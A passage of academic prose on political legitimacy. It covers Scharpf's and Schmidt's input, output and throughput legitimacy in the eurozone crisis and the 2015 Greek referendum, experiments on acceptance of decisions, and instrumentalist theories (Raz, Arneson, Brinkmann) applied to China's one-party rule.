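The other reason to obey a government is that it can solve problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. A taxpayer who would rather keep her money may still have reason to pay for flood defences, because no household can build them by itself.

Output legitimacy has a positive side, solving problems, and a negative side, preventing abuse of power. The two can conflict because any institution that can block an abuse may also block a solution. Britain concentrates power in its government, while Germany divides it among coalition partners, a second chamber and a strong constitutional court. Scharpf attributes such differences to history and does not expect countries to converge.

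The positive side assumes that a state can solve its people's problems. Scharpf argues that economic interdependence has weakened this assumption. When Germany's central bank raised interest rates in the years before the euro, people in France could lose their jobs because of a decision that no French voter had authorised. Governments can respond by negotiating, and Scharpf uses a small model to show the drawbacks of doing so.

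Three countries share a problem that none can solve alone. Solutions lie along a line, with doing nothing at 0. Voters want a solution at 1 in country A, 3 in country B and 5 in country C. Each country's loss is the distance between the outcome and what its voters want.

| Outcome | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement (0) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| A's preferred solution (1) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
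| B's preferred solution (3) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C's preferred solution (5) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B's solution, with B and C each paying A 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If every government had to deliver exactly what its voters asked for, there would be no agreement, and the three countries' losses would add up to 9, the highest total in the table. B's solution has the lowest total, but A would veto it, because A would lose 2 under it and only 1 with no agreement. If B and C each pay A one unit, all three do better than with no agreement, and nobody does worse than under A's solution.

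The last row is good for output legitimacy but awkward for input legitimacy. A's voters asked for 1 and got 3 plus some money. Their ministers can say it was the best deal available, but the evidence is in confidential talks, and negotiators bargaining in public would probably never have reached it. Parliament then receives a finished text that it can only accept or reject. If an opposition party accuses the ministers of accepting a bad deal, voters have no good way to check.

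### How the European Union relied on its members

The European Union (EU) faces this difficulty constantly, and Scharpf doubts that it has the shared identity that would justify majority rule across Europe. He thinks the EU could govern for decades because it relied on the legitimacy of its member states. Citizens deal with their own country's tax office and courts, even when the rules come from Brussels. National governments agreed to the treaties, have a say in most new laws and implement them, and voters can vote those governments out. Scharpf calls this arrangement legitimacy intermediation.

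Input legitimacy through national governments never covered bodies in which those governments have no vote, such as the European Central Bank (ECB). Many countries have independent central banks whose mandates their parliaments can change, but changing the ECB's mandate requires a treaty amendment that every member state must ratify. The ECB's claim to decide therefore rested entirely on the belief that a single monetary policy would produce good results for everyone.

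### The crisis and the rescue loans

Scharpf thinks that belief was mistaken. The ECB set one interest rate for very different economies. It was too high for Germany, which was in recession from 2001 to 2005, and too low for Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, where cheap credit fed booms in spending and property. When the financial crisis of 2008 cut off the credit, the booms collapsed and governments borrowed heavily. Early in 2010 investors began to doubt that Greece could repay its debts.

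The other euro governments lent money to Greece that May and to other countries later. In return, borrowers had to cut budgets, lay off public employees, raise consumption taxes and loosen labour laws. Officials from the European Commission, the ECB and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), known together as the Troika, monitored whether borrowers met these conditions.

On the output side, Scharpf argues that the programmes addressed the governments' debts but made the wider slump worse, because cuts reduced demand, jobs and tax revenue in economies that were already shrinking. Creditors blamed irresponsible budgets. That explanation partly fits Greece, which had understated its deficit, but not Ireland or Spain, whose public debts were far below the EU's limit before the crisis.

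On the input side, debtor countries lost control of decisions that elections are supposed to settle. Before Portugal's election in June 2011, every party that might have governed had to promise to carry out the bailout programme whatever the result. Later that year the Greek prime minister, George Papandreou, announced a referendum on a new rescue deal but withdrew it within days under pressure from other euro governments. Margaret Thatcher's economic policies had also hurt many people in Britain, but she had to defend them to the voters they affected. Greeks could see that Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy were among those making the decisions, but they could not vote against either of them.

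Creditor countries also lost some control. Their parliaments had to guarantee ever larger sums on terms that ministers had already settled, and rejecting those terms would have risked the collapse of the euro. Scharpf concedes that Germany and Finland kept more control than most, Germany by shaping the agreements and Finland by winning special protection.

Scharpf's most important claim is that German and Finnish voters can authorise their governments to accept common rules that also bind Germany and Finland, but not to impose special sacrifices on Greeks. He makes the same objection to rules that the EU adopted in 2011, under which the Commission can recommend policies to a country with economic imbalances and seek penalties if it refuses. Only the other governments vote on the matter, and Scharpf compares the excluded government to a defendant in a criminal trial.

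When its parliament voted for the programme, Greece was not an ordinary borrower that could take its business elsewhere. Refusing meant bankruptcy and perhaps a chaotic exit from the euro, and Greece no longer had its own currency to fall back on. The lenders weren't ordinary either, because a Greek default threatened French and German banks, so the loans protected creditor countries as well. A creditor's argument that nobody forced Greece to borrow, that lenders may set conditions, and that Greece consented and so cannot complain, on the principle that favours unanimity, is therefore unconvincing.

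Scharpf's argument about output legitimacy is weaker. He concedes that the effects of leaving the euro were radically uncertain, so he cannot show that a different policy would have left Greeks better off. The programmes ended in Ireland in 2013, Portugal in 2014 and Greece in 2018, and all three countries kept the euro, but Greek unemployment passed 27% in 2013. Judging the programmes by these results requires guessing what would have happened without them.

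### The Greek referendum of 5 July 2015

In January 2015 Greeks elected a government led by Alexis Tsipras, whose left-wing party, Syriza, had promised to end the cuts. Early on 27 June, after five months of failed negotiations, he announced a referendum on whether to accept a draft agreement that the Commission, the ECB and the IMF had submitted two days earlier. The ballot identified the proposal by the titles of two technical documents, one on reforms and the other on whether Greece could sustain its debt.

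The vote took place eight days after the announcement. By then the banks had closed, people could withdraw only €60 a day, and the existing loan programme had expired, so the proposal on the ballot was no longer on offer. The No side won by 61.3% to 38.7%, on a turnout of 62.5%.

On 13 July, after a summit that lasted through the night, Tsipras agreed to negotiate a new programme worth up to €86 billion over three years. Greece had to raise value-added tax, reform pensions and put state assets into a fund for privatisation. It also had to agree draft laws in relevant areas with the lenders before showing them to parliament. Two days later the Greek parliament passed the first measures by 229 votes to 64, though many members of Tsipras's own party voted against them.

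Strictly speaking, the Greek government didn't defy the referendum result, because voters had rejected one document and the government signed another. Few No voters can have found this satisfying. One condition in Kenneth May's theorem about majority rule is that the result must respond to votes, and here the votes seem to have changed little, since a Yes would probably have led to a similar programme, perhaps under different ministers.

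Tsipras's best defence is that voters wanted two things he couldn't deliver together. They rejected the conditions, while polls showed that a large majority wanted to keep the euro. They weren't asked on the ballot which they would give up. He called an election for September and won it with 35.5% of the vote on a turnout of 56.6%. However, the main opposition party had also voted for the new programme, so voters could choose who would carry it out but had little chance of stopping it, as in Portugal in 2011.

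The other euro governments had mandates too. In Finland, a party that had campaigned against bailouts had just entered the government after an election. Latvia, which was poorer than Greece per head, helped back the rescue fund. On 17 July the German parliament approved negotiations by 439 votes to 119. A Finnish voter could fairly ask why 3.6 million Greeks should decide what happened to her taxes.

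Both sides were right about the limits of the other's mandate. Greek voters could authorise their government to refuse the loan conditions but could not oblige Finns to lend, and Finnish voters could refuse to lend but had no say over Greek pensions. Because the two countries shared a currency, neither could settle the matter alone.

A vote across the whole euro area would not have solved the problem. The euro countries had about 340 million people, of whom fewer than 11 million, about 3%, were Greek. A common vote on Greek pensions would have put the Greeks in the position of Weiler's Danes. A pure proceduralist could call such a vote fair only after showing that these 340 million people were the right group to vote, and who should be in the voting group was also the question in dispute in Ceylon.

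### Throughput legitimacy

Vivien Schmidt thinks input and output leave out how officials make decisions in between. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, lists five criteria for throughput:

- efficacy, meaning that officials work competently and without needless delay;
- accountability, meaning that somebody can make them answer for what they do;
- transparency, meaning that the public can find out what they are doing;
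- inclusiveness, meaning a fair balance among the groups they hear; and
- openness, meaning that they are willing to hear any group with an interest in the policy.

Efficacy is different from effectiveness, which belongs to output. How well an office is run does not determine whether the policy it carries out is good. The criteria can also conflict, for example when officials consult every interested group and so take too long to decide.

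The referendum did badly on several of these points. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, complained that eight days' notice was too short. The lenders did no better, since the finance ministers of the euro countries took the main decisions in the Eurogroup, an informal body that, as Schmidt notes, is accountable to nobody.

Her main claim is that input and output legitimacy can offset each other, but good throughput cannot make up for a failure in either. People may accept a central bank they never voted for if prices stay stable, and may accept a failed policy if they chose it themselves. Well-kept minutes do not help a pensioner whose income has fallen by a third under a policy she voted against. Bad throughput can still do damage, as in 1999, when the whole European Commission resigned over nepotism and abusive contracts and the scandal obscured the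 Commission's achievements.

In an earlier paper, *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) was more hopeful, suggesting that better processes, participation and results could strengthen one another in a "virtuous circle". This is compatible with the later position, since a process can improve results without being a substitute for them. For example, when Swiss councils took over citizenship decisions and had to give reasons, more applicants succeeded.

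The claim that input and output can offset each other is more doubtful if it means that a surplus of one makes up for any failure of the other. A large vote might excuse a dam that produces too little electricity, but it is much harder to see how it could excuse closing the temples, which is a failure on the negative side of output. Schmidt partly avoids this problem by including respect for minority rights in her account of input, though this brings part of the substance of decisions into the category that sounds most procedural.

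Her account of the later crisis shows how bad throughput can accompany better output. She argues that from about 2010 EU officials quietly loosened the budget rules while denying it. Economic results improved, but northern Europeans suspected favouritism, southern Europeans thought the strict rules were still in force, and nobody could hold officials responsible for a policy they didn't acknowledge. Under its next president, Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission began to admit to the flexibility and set out rules for it.

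In 2012 Scharpf had made a similar suggestion, which he called "somewhat cynical". If the ECB lent to governments directly, taxpayers in creditor countries would notice less, public anger would fall, and the conditions could become milder. This might reduce the *need* for legitimacy, but it would not give anyone a better right to decide, since a policy can become less controversial without becoming fairer if fewer people know about it.

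### Do people accept decisions because of how others made them?

Schmidt and Scharpf both make predictions about what citizens will put up with, and political scientists have tested similar predictions in experiments. Many psychologists hold that people will accept a decision they dislike if they think officials made it fairly. If so, governments could win consent for painful policies through procedures that citizens consider fair.

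*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) challenged this with 28 experiments in Sweden. In most of them, people read about an imagined decision, such as whether their town should ban religious symbols in schools, and said which result they wanted. The researchers then told each person who had decided (voters in a referendum, elected politicians or expert officials) and what the decision was, choosing both at random. Participants rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept the result.

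In nine experiments with real money, researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. Some classes voted on the choice, while in others an expert or representatives decided.

The table gives results from four of the experiments. An effect of 1 equals the full distance from complete refusal to complete acceptance.

| Decision | Participants | Procedures compared | Effect of the better procedure | Effect of getting one's way |
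|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on religious symbols | 312 adults at Gothenburg's main station | Referendum or expert officials | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Class money | 202 pupils | Class vote or expert | 0.039 | 0.176 |
| Class money | 210 pupils | Honest vote, or one where the organisers forced a second vote | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| Local ban on begging | 1,001 adults from a national panel | Referendum or elected council | 0.024 | 0.416 |

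In the first experiment, holding a referendum raised people's ratings of fairness by 0.285, and each additional point of fairness raised acceptance by 0.378. The referendum therefore raised acceptance by 0.108 through fairness, and a tiny effect in the other direction reduced the total to 0.097. So a procedure can look much fairer without making people much more willing to accept its result.

Getting the result they wanted directly raised people's acceptance by 0.323. It also raised their rating of the process's fairness by 0.196, although winners and losers had read about an identical process. In 25 of the 27 main experiments, people judged a process fairer when it gave them the result they wanted. This is a problem for Stuart Hampshire's hope that people who disagree about results can at least agree about procedures.

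The findings are limited because most participants were pupils, all were in Sweden, and nearly all the procedures were ones a reasonable person could defend. No experiment compared a referendum with a decision by a bribed official. When the organisers openly interfered with a vote, the procedure mattered more than in most of the other school experiments. Esaiasson and colleagues add that fair procedures may still build trust over many years, which their experiments could not measure.

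Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2019), in *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, give procedures a somewhat larger role. They surveyed 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas in France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, asking them to compare descriptions of bodies that might run part of their region. They varied at random how well each body performed, how much say citizens had, how open its decision-making was and how much power it held. This method, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature matters when people weigh several at once.

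Good results mattered most, but participation and openness made a body more attractive whether or not it performed well. Participation mattered somewhat more for bodies with a lot of formal authority. These findings count against the theory of "stealth democracy", which holds that people care little about how officials decide as long as things go well. *Why it's not just about the outcome*, a summary for general readers by Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski, opens with Berlin's new airport, then still unfinished, which had caused controversy over both the use of public money and citizens' lack of involvement.

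The survey also bears on Schmidt's claim that good process can't make up for poor results. If openness increases the appeal of a badly performing body about as much as that of a well-performing one, then good process does make up for poor results in part, and her claim holds only in the weaker form that it can't do so entirely.

### Turnout, margins and losers

Citizens care about the size of a majority, whereas for a pure proceduralist a fair vote is equally legitimate whether it passes by one ballot or by a million. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional legitimacy*, asked Norwegians about imagined referendums on joining the EU, varying turnout, the size of the majority and the result. Arnesen (2019), in *How turnout, majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result*, reports that the share who thought the government should follow the result ranged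 from nearly everyone to about a quarter.

Losers were much less likely than winners to think that the government should act on the vote, and it took a larger majority to persuade them. Arnesen concludes that getting people to agree on what counts as a fair procedure will be difficult, if not impossible. He contrasts his findings with President Erdoğan's remark, after Turkey's narrow constitutional referendum of 2017, that it doesn't matter whether a team wins 1–0 or 5–0.

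Turnout and margins matter partly because they are evidence of what the whole community wants. If a change passes with 51% of the vote on a 40% turnout, about a fifth of the electorate has voted for it, and the people who stayed at home might have reversed the result. No won the Greek referendum by a comfortable margin, but 36% of registered voters voted for it.

People also accept an unwelcome decision more readily when it keeps things as they are than when it changes them. Arnesen found this in survey experiments with 17,956 people in six European countries, reported in *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule*. In *Beyond the Ballot*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) found that this bias towards the status quo also shaped acceptance across seven countries. Many citizens evidently don't share the assumption in May's theorem that a voting rule should treat both options alike, at least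 for a decision as large as joining or leaving the EU.

That would also give some support to people who want a higher threshold for closing temples than for leaving them open. But the same bias would make it harder to reopen temples that had been closed for years.

### Why acceptance is not legitimacy

These experiments measure legitimacy beliefs, and the imagined temple vote shows how far a poll of such beliefs could mislead. Suppose all the winners and a quarter of the losers think the government should enforce the law. Out of 800,000 voters, 432,000 winners and 92,000 losers accept it, or 65.5% of the total. If the law had passed with 90% of the vote, the same assumptions would give 740,000, or 92.5%. Measured acceptance rises as the minority shrinks, even though a smaller minority has more to fear.

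Asking only the losers would be better, since the winners' approval mostly reflects that they won. But losers may accept a decision because they think it fair, because they have given up, or because they don't know that officials broke the rules. They may also reject a fair decision. *Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, an experimental study of referendums, starts from the idea that people who keep losing come to doubt the process whether or not it is fair. If so, their distrust doesn't prove that they have been wronged, though Christiano's argument about persistent minorities shows that they may have been.

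The Swedish findings don't show that substantive theories are right, even though outcomes mattered much more than procedures. Esaiasson and colleagues measured whether people got the outcome they wanted, for whatever reason, not whether it was just. A voter who wanted the temples closed got his way when they closed, whether or not closing them was just. The findings don't refute procedural theories either, because a proceduralist holds that losers ought to accept the result of a fair vote, and many people fail to do what they ought to do.

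The findings matter to arguments that depend on how people behave. One defence of referendums is that they will reconcile the losers to the result, and the evidence is against that prediction. Scharpf starts from the practical point that governments need willing compliance, which also gives them a reason to find out what people will accept. But a government that used these studies to make an unjust decision look fair would not gain a right to the obedience it won.

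Even as a record of what people believe, a survey depends on honest answers. A Swede risks nothing by telling a polling company that the council decided unfairly, so her answer is easier to interpret than one given under one-party rule.

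## China: a claim to rule based on results

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949 without competitive national elections, so it cannot tell discontented citizens that they had an equal say. Much of its case for ruling rests instead on results, above all the rapid economic growth since the late 1970s and the enormous fall in the number of very poor people. Critics point to other results, such as censorship, the imprisonment of dissidents and the mass detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the far west of the country. Unlike the temple vote, where a proper procedure led to an unjust law, this is a case of rulers offering good results to make up for a missing procedure.

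The political theorist Daniel Bell defends political meritocracy, in which a country selects leaders for their ability rather than by popular election. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) describes the non-democratic meritocracy found to some extent in China as arguably the most compelling alternative to representative democracy today. It also criticizes most arguments for democracy as extremely vague about which systems they compare it with.

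A pure proceduralist can reject the party's claim without examining its economic record. The claim depends on some form of instrumentalism, which judges procedures only by their results. Joseph Raz, Richard Arneson and Matthias Brinkmann have each developed a version of that view, but none of their theories automatically implies that the Chinese government is legitimate.

### Raz: authority as a service

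Raz, a legal philosopher, held that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his account as three theses:

1. *Dependence.* An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. If two neighbours ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute over a fence, she should decide by what already bears on it, such as the deeds to the land.
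2. *Normal justification.* The usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you will probably act better on the reasons that apply to you if you treat his directives as binding than if you try to work everything out yourself.
3. *Pre-emption.* A legitimate directive replaces those reasons in your thinking. The neighbour who lost shouldn't put the arbitrator's ruling on one side of the scales and the deeds on the other, because she has already taken the deeds into account.

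Raz illustrated his argument with a financial expert who makes the right decision about selling shares in 20% more cases than you do. Suppose you would get 50 decisions out of 100 right and she would get 60. If your mistakes are independent of hers, you are both right in 30 cases, she alone is right in 30, and you alone are right in 20. If you always follow her, you get 60 right. If you treat her opinion as one more consideration and side with yourself in half of your disagreements, you get 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 right, which is better than ignoring her but worse than always following her.

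Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, cites Waldron, who accepts New Jersey's authority over speed limits because he will drive more safely by following them than by working out the best speed for each stretch of road. A one-party state can have authority of this kind. Suppose a Chinese lorry driver reaches a bridge with a weight limit. She cannot inspect the girders, but the engineers who set the limit could. She therefore does better by obeying the sign, even though nobody elected the minister of transport.

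But the test applies separately to each person and each matter. The engineers' skill gives them no authority over which religion the driver should practise, and a ministry that is excellent at building railways may be a poor judge of novels. Raz also excluded matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. A government that chose better husbands for women than they chose for themselves would still have no authority over whom they married. So a long record of growth might establish the party's authority over interest rates and bridges but not over worship.

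### Arneson: better than any feasible alternative

Arneson judges whole systems of government by their results. In his 2003 article *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, he argues that when a democratic government is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative would. He agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic, but he thinks this depends on how democracies and their rivals actually perform.

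Because the test is comparative, a government can pass it with a bad record or fail it with a good one. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, points out that one could defend an undemocratic system for Canada even if its results would be miserable, as long as every other available system would do slightly worse.

The same reasoning makes growth figures hard to use as evidence of legitimacy, because they don't show how well the best feasible alternative would have done. Suppose income per head grows by 6% a year for 30 years, multiplying it by 5.7. The government has done its people a great service if the alternative would have achieved 4% a year, which multiplies income by only 3.2, but it has held them back if the alternative would have achieved 7%, which multiplies income by 7.6.

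The alternatives also include other dictatorships, which Arneson says differ from one another in ways that matter. His example is the Soviet leader Nikolai Bukharin, who in the 1920s argued for private farming, slow industrial growth and wide cultural freedom, though not political freedom. After 1928 the Soviet Union went through brutal forced collectivisation instead. Arneson adds that he is no historian and that Bukharin's policies might have been disastrous too.

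This weakens a common defence of Beijing. Even if China could not have held national elections in 1990 without chaos, it would not follow that building factories required the party to jail poets and lawyers. To pass Arneson's test, the government must do better than any democracy or other one-party state that China could have had.

Much then depends on what "feasible" means, and Arneson distinguishes two readings. On the first, a system is feasible if it could be installed once enough people were persuaded to help install it. On the second, a system is feasible if it could win enough support now, given people's present beliefs. The second reading is much more favorable to an established party. If its censors have kept people from hearing about alternatives, few will support one, and the party can truthfully say that none is feasible. An instrumentalist who wants to avoid rewarding censorship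 has to use the first reading, at least when judging whether a government deserves its power.

There are also options between the present system and full democracy. Arneson thinks instrumentalists should ask how democratic a country ought to be on each of several dimensions. China could have freer newspapers or more local elections without changing everything at once, and each change would need its own comparison.

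### Brinkmann: a permission to use power

In *An Instrumentalist Theory of Political Legitimacy*, Brinkmann (2024) judges power by whether it promotes justice. He also rejects the mainstream view that legitimate institutions must have authority, a contrast Wendt (2025) draws in a review of the book. For Brinkmann, a government can have moral permission to exercise power over people without being able to give anyone binding orders.

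Brinkmann's theory requires neither elections nor consent. Even so, in Oberdiek's illustration of the theory, Brinkmann would not recognise Xi Jinping's government as legitimate, although governments around the world do.

The explanation is that Brinkmann, in the book's chapter *An Abstract Theory of Justice*, bases justice on two features of individuals, their welfare and their dignity. Justice therefore includes both goals and limits, which he calls aims and constraints. Lifting a family out of poverty serves an aim. Torturing a prisoner would violate a constraint, if anything does, and a government can't make up for the violation by helping another thousand families.

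The weak point of Brinkmann's theory is its incomplete account of justice. Oberdiek, who calls the book superb, notes that Brinkmann says little more than that justice would be broadly liberal, a gap Brinkmann himself acknowledges. A defender of the party could keep the structure of the theory, replace liberal justice with a standard that puts material security first, and reach the opposite conclusion. Brinkmann's instrumentalism therefore can't settle the argument with the party by itself, because the two sides would still have to argue about what people are owed.

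### One unjust law in a good system

Suppose that a one-party government performs well by each of these standards, and then closes one faith's temples by decree.

On Raz's account, a mistaken directive can still bind. Arbitration would be pointless if the loser could ignore every ruling she thought wrong, and Raz requires only that an authority's honest judgement be a reliable guide in the long run. The lorry driver should therefore obey the weight limit even if the engineers have set it a little too low. But the government's authority over bridges doesn't extend to the temple decree, because the government has no special competence in religion and worship is among the matters people should decide for themselves.

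Arneson's criterion concerns how a system operates over time, so one bad decree doesn't make an otherwise superior system illegitimate. The decree still counts against the system in the comparison, as would a feasible reform that kept the economic policy and reopened the temples. The criterion's implications are less clear for a worshipper deciding whether to break the padlock, because even the best system may contain laws that nobody should have passed, and she could know that the system is the best without knowing which of its laws to obey.

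Brinkmann applies legitimacy to any organised scheme for exercising power, including a county's police force or a country's housing policy, so he can judge units smaller than the state. One could call the Chinese pension system legitimate and the detention camps illegitimate without first reaching an overall judgment of the country.

Brinkmann also considers an exception that governments often invoke. Most theorists agree that extreme injustice defeats legitimacy, but some think an injustice may be permissible if it is necessary to avoid a greater evil. He replies that his argument still works if it covers only unnecessary injustice. A party that defends repression as necessary for stability is claiming this exception, so it must show that nothing milder would have kept the peace. Arneson's test requires the same comparison with a gentler dictatorship.

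The philosopher Jake Monaghan proposes a stricter test for theories that base legitimacy on reliable procedures. He argues that a procedure can't make its result legitimate if its failure was predictable, or if its failures fall disproportionately on certain people. Under this test, the system imagined earlier, which makes 90 good laws in 100 and aims the 10 bad ones at the same minority, can't make those 10 laws legitimate. A Uyghur could answer praise of the party's average performance in the same way, by granting that the party is usually competent but pointing out that its failures predictably harm Uyghurs.

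### Does knowing better give anyone a right to rule?

An old argument for government by the competent compares politics with medicine. The argument is that nobody would hold a vote on how to treat a dying patient, so we shouldn't hold one on how to govern a country. Estlund (2003), in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, named rule by those who know best "epistocracy". To make the strongest case for it, he supposed that the wise would also be public-spirited enough to do what they thought best. An actual ruling party would have to prove its public spirit separately.

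The comparison with medicine leaves out the patient's agreement. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund observes that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, not her expertise. A skilled surgeon who drags a stranger off the street and removes his diseased appendix has wronged him, even if he recovers.

An instrumentalist can reply that most people, in Canada as in China, have never consented to their government, so if expertise without consent gives no right to rule, elected governments lack that right too. A surgeon may also operate on an unconscious patient because there is no way to ask him, and states are in a similar position, since none could get every citizen's consent and still function. This is a fair reply to anyone who insists on actual consent, but it helps a one-party state less than it helps a democracy. Unlike the unconscious patient, adults in China can be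 asked, and their rulers could ask them far more than they do.

Rondel presses the objection against Raz, a democrat who justified democracy by its ability to deliver sound decisions. Rondel doubts that voters are reliable, and thinks expertise fits badly with democracy anyway, because democracy includes everyone and counts each person equally, whereas experts are by definition a minority whose opinions deserve extra weight. If soundness were all that mattered, a one-party state with a better record would have the better claim to rule. Rondel concludes that part of democracy's authority must come from the moral quality of its procedures.

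Raz could accept the conditional and deny that the party meets its condition, since his test would still require proof for each person and each matter. Brinkmann's more radical answer is that he never claimed good results give anyone a right to command. But this answer is of little use to the party, which wants people to think that disobeying it would be wrong.

Choosing the experts is also a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy describes the demographic objection that any test of expertise is likely to select people from similar backgrounds who share the same blind spots. If an examination for senior officials favoured the children of city professionals, those selected might all be clever and honest and still write land laws that ruin farmers, because none of them had ever depended on farming. John Stuart Mill thought a country could have both competence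 and inclusion if it gave everyone at least one vote and gave educated people more. The same objection would apply to the educated voters in his scheme, but farmers could at least use their votes to protest.

### Who judges the results?

Brinkmann describes a conscript, Anthony, who searches diligently for a justification of the war he must fight and finds none. The war is just, but only a few top politicians and diplomats know why, and they are keeping the reasons secret. Something seems wrong with forcing him to fight. Critics suspect that instrumentalism puts all citizens in Anthony's position, because ordinary people may have no way to find out whether a government does better than the alternatives.

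Brinkmann replies, as he does about the student who drops out of college, that legitimacy can be as hard to see as injustice. If he is right, the suspicion is no reason to reject instrumentalism, but it is still a problem for a government that wants people to accept its claim. The party that cites its results also controls the newspapers that report them and the courts where someone might dispute them, and it can punish people who publish different numbers. Its claim might still be true, but citizens would have more reason to believe it if the party let critics check it.

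Control over information can damage a government's results. The philosopher John Dewey argued that even the best experts need the public to tell them where the troubles lie. Amartya Sen similarly argued that democracies avoid famines because politicians who face elections and a free press have strong incentives to respond when poor people need help. During the Great Leap Forward, the party's campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming, local officials in China reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain on the basis of those reports, and millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961.

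The same party ruled during the famine and the boom, so any judgment of its results also depends on the starting date. Its record since the late 1970s is one of the most impressive in economic history, but its record since 1949 includes one of the worst famines ever. A defender can say that the party learned from its mistakes, which is partly true. But its claim to rule then depends on whether its present methods would prevent another disaster, when officials still have reason to hide bad news from their superiors.

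### When results get worse

A claim to rule based on performance seems to lapse when performance fails. Thomas Hobbes accepted this. He thought a ruler who won power through threats was as legitimate as one the people had set up by agreement, provided he protected them. Once he could no longer protect them, they lost their reason to obey him.

The instrumentalist versions are less fragile than this suggests. Arneson's test covers a system's operation over time, so one bad year is little evidence against the system, and no evidence if a worldwide recession would have hurt every feasible alternative as badly. Raz's test concerns long-run reliability. On either view, a government could fail to deliver growth for a decade and remain legitimate if nobody else could have delivered it.

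If people believe a government is legitimate because they get richer every year, they have a reason to reconsider when they stop getting richer, even if no feasible alternative would do better. Electoral systems have some protection from this because voters can replace the government and keep the constitution, as angry Greek voters did in January 2015. Where one party is both the government and the system, dissatisfaction with its policies can easily become dissatisfaction with the regime. The party can change its leaders or appeal to other results, such as order or national strength, but it can fail to deliver those too.

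The philosopher Bernard Williams held that order is necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. In his view, a state must provide basic goods such as security and stability, and it must also justify to its people how it provides them. A state that keeps the streets safe by locking up everyone who might complain meets the first requirement but not the second, because safe streets don't justify the imprisonment to the people imprisoned.

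### Equality as a result

Some critics think it is a mistake to treat political equality as only a matter of procedure. They argue that living among equals is good for people, so a system that ranks some citizens above others has produced a bad result, however fast the economy grows.

Arneson agrees that equality can count, since instrumentalism leaves open which results matter. He considers Niko Kolodny's account of social equality as a candidate. Kolodny objects to relations in which some people have greater power or authority over others, or have personal attributes that attract more consideration than other people's. One-party rule seems objectionable on this account, since the leaders have far more power and authority than anybody else.

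Arneson argues that an undemocratic government might come closest to the ideal of equality. He imagines a leader whom nobody can rival, and who uses that position to maintain equal relations among everyone else. No landlord bullies a tenant and no caste looks down on another. The leader's position is an enormous exception to equality, but the only one. Arneson contrasts this with mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, supposing that its stable Protestant majority passed laws subordinating Catholics in many ways while every Catholic kept the vote and free speech. That society would be both democratic and rigidly hierarchical.

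Kolodny could reply with his view that unavoidable inequalities are less bad, or not bad at all, to the degree that everyone has an equal influence over their terms. No dictatorship can provide equal influence. Arneson answers that it would be implausible to give this one consideration enormous weight, and the Northern Irish case supports him.

His two cases don't have equal force, though. The Northern Ireland case, which is close to something that really happened, shows that votes are not enough for equality. The egalitarian dictator is only a possibility. Nothing prevents such a leader, or the next one, from deciding that some people matter less, and no one below could do anything about it. A real party also has millions of members and officials, many with power over their neighbours, so the inequality probably wouldn't be limited to the top. Kolodny would accept a system in which nobody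 had any influence, for instance if chance decided everything, but this doesn't help the party's case, because under its rule some people have a great deal of influence.

Brinkmann's *Democracy as a Secondary Value* explores a position between the two camps. Perhaps people should value democracy for its own sake, but only a little, so that outcomes often matter much more. Democracy might be a minor goal, a constraint that gives way fairly easily, or something valuable only under certain conditions. On the first two versions, a one-party state would start at a disadvantage that sufficiently better results could overcome, so the dispute would again depend on evidence.

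### What democracy delivers

China's growth record supports the party's claim to rule less than it seems to. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on democracy, argued in 2019 that democracy promotes economic growth. If they are right, China's growth is no evidence that countries in general do better without elections. China might still be an exception, because a finding about the average country doesn't establish how such a large and unusual one would have grown as a democracy.

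The same entry reports a robust correlation between well-functioning democratic institutions and strong protection of core liberal rights, including fair trials, bodily integrity and freedom of expression. Some of this correlation is true by definition, because a country without free speech or free association could hardly have well-functioning democratic institutions. The correlation with fair trials and freedom from torture is more informative, because a country could in principle hold honest elections and still torture its prisoners. Even then, democracy and these protections might have a common cause, such as a long tradition of independent courts.

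Evidence from changes within a country avoids some of these difficulties. After African Americans regained the vote in the United States in 1965, they secured many more benefits from the state than before. They were the same people in the same places, but politicians now needed their support. Mill had predicted that sharing political power would force rulers to consider the interests of more people. Other things also changed in the 1960s, so the vote doesn't explain all of the gains. Still, the reverse happened in Ceylon, where the plantation workers lost the vote and governments then divided them up by quota.

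This argument doesn't require wise voters. Critics of democracy have plenty of evidence that voters know little about politics and reason in ways that protect their existing loyalties. The political scientist Samuel Bagg thinks the critics have been winning that debate so far, but that democracy can still be defended by its results. A farmer may have no idea what the central bank should do, but she knows if officials have taken her land, and a government that needs her vote has a reason to listen.

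Nobody has the evidence to rank all feasible regimes by their results. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* notes that a ranking would take detailed information about those regimes and their consequences, and that the world doesn't vary systematically enough to provide it. This uncertainty affects both sides, but it is more awkward for rulers whose claim depends on having done better than anyone else could, because an elected government with a middling record can also say that its citizens chose it.

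### Surveys under one-party rule

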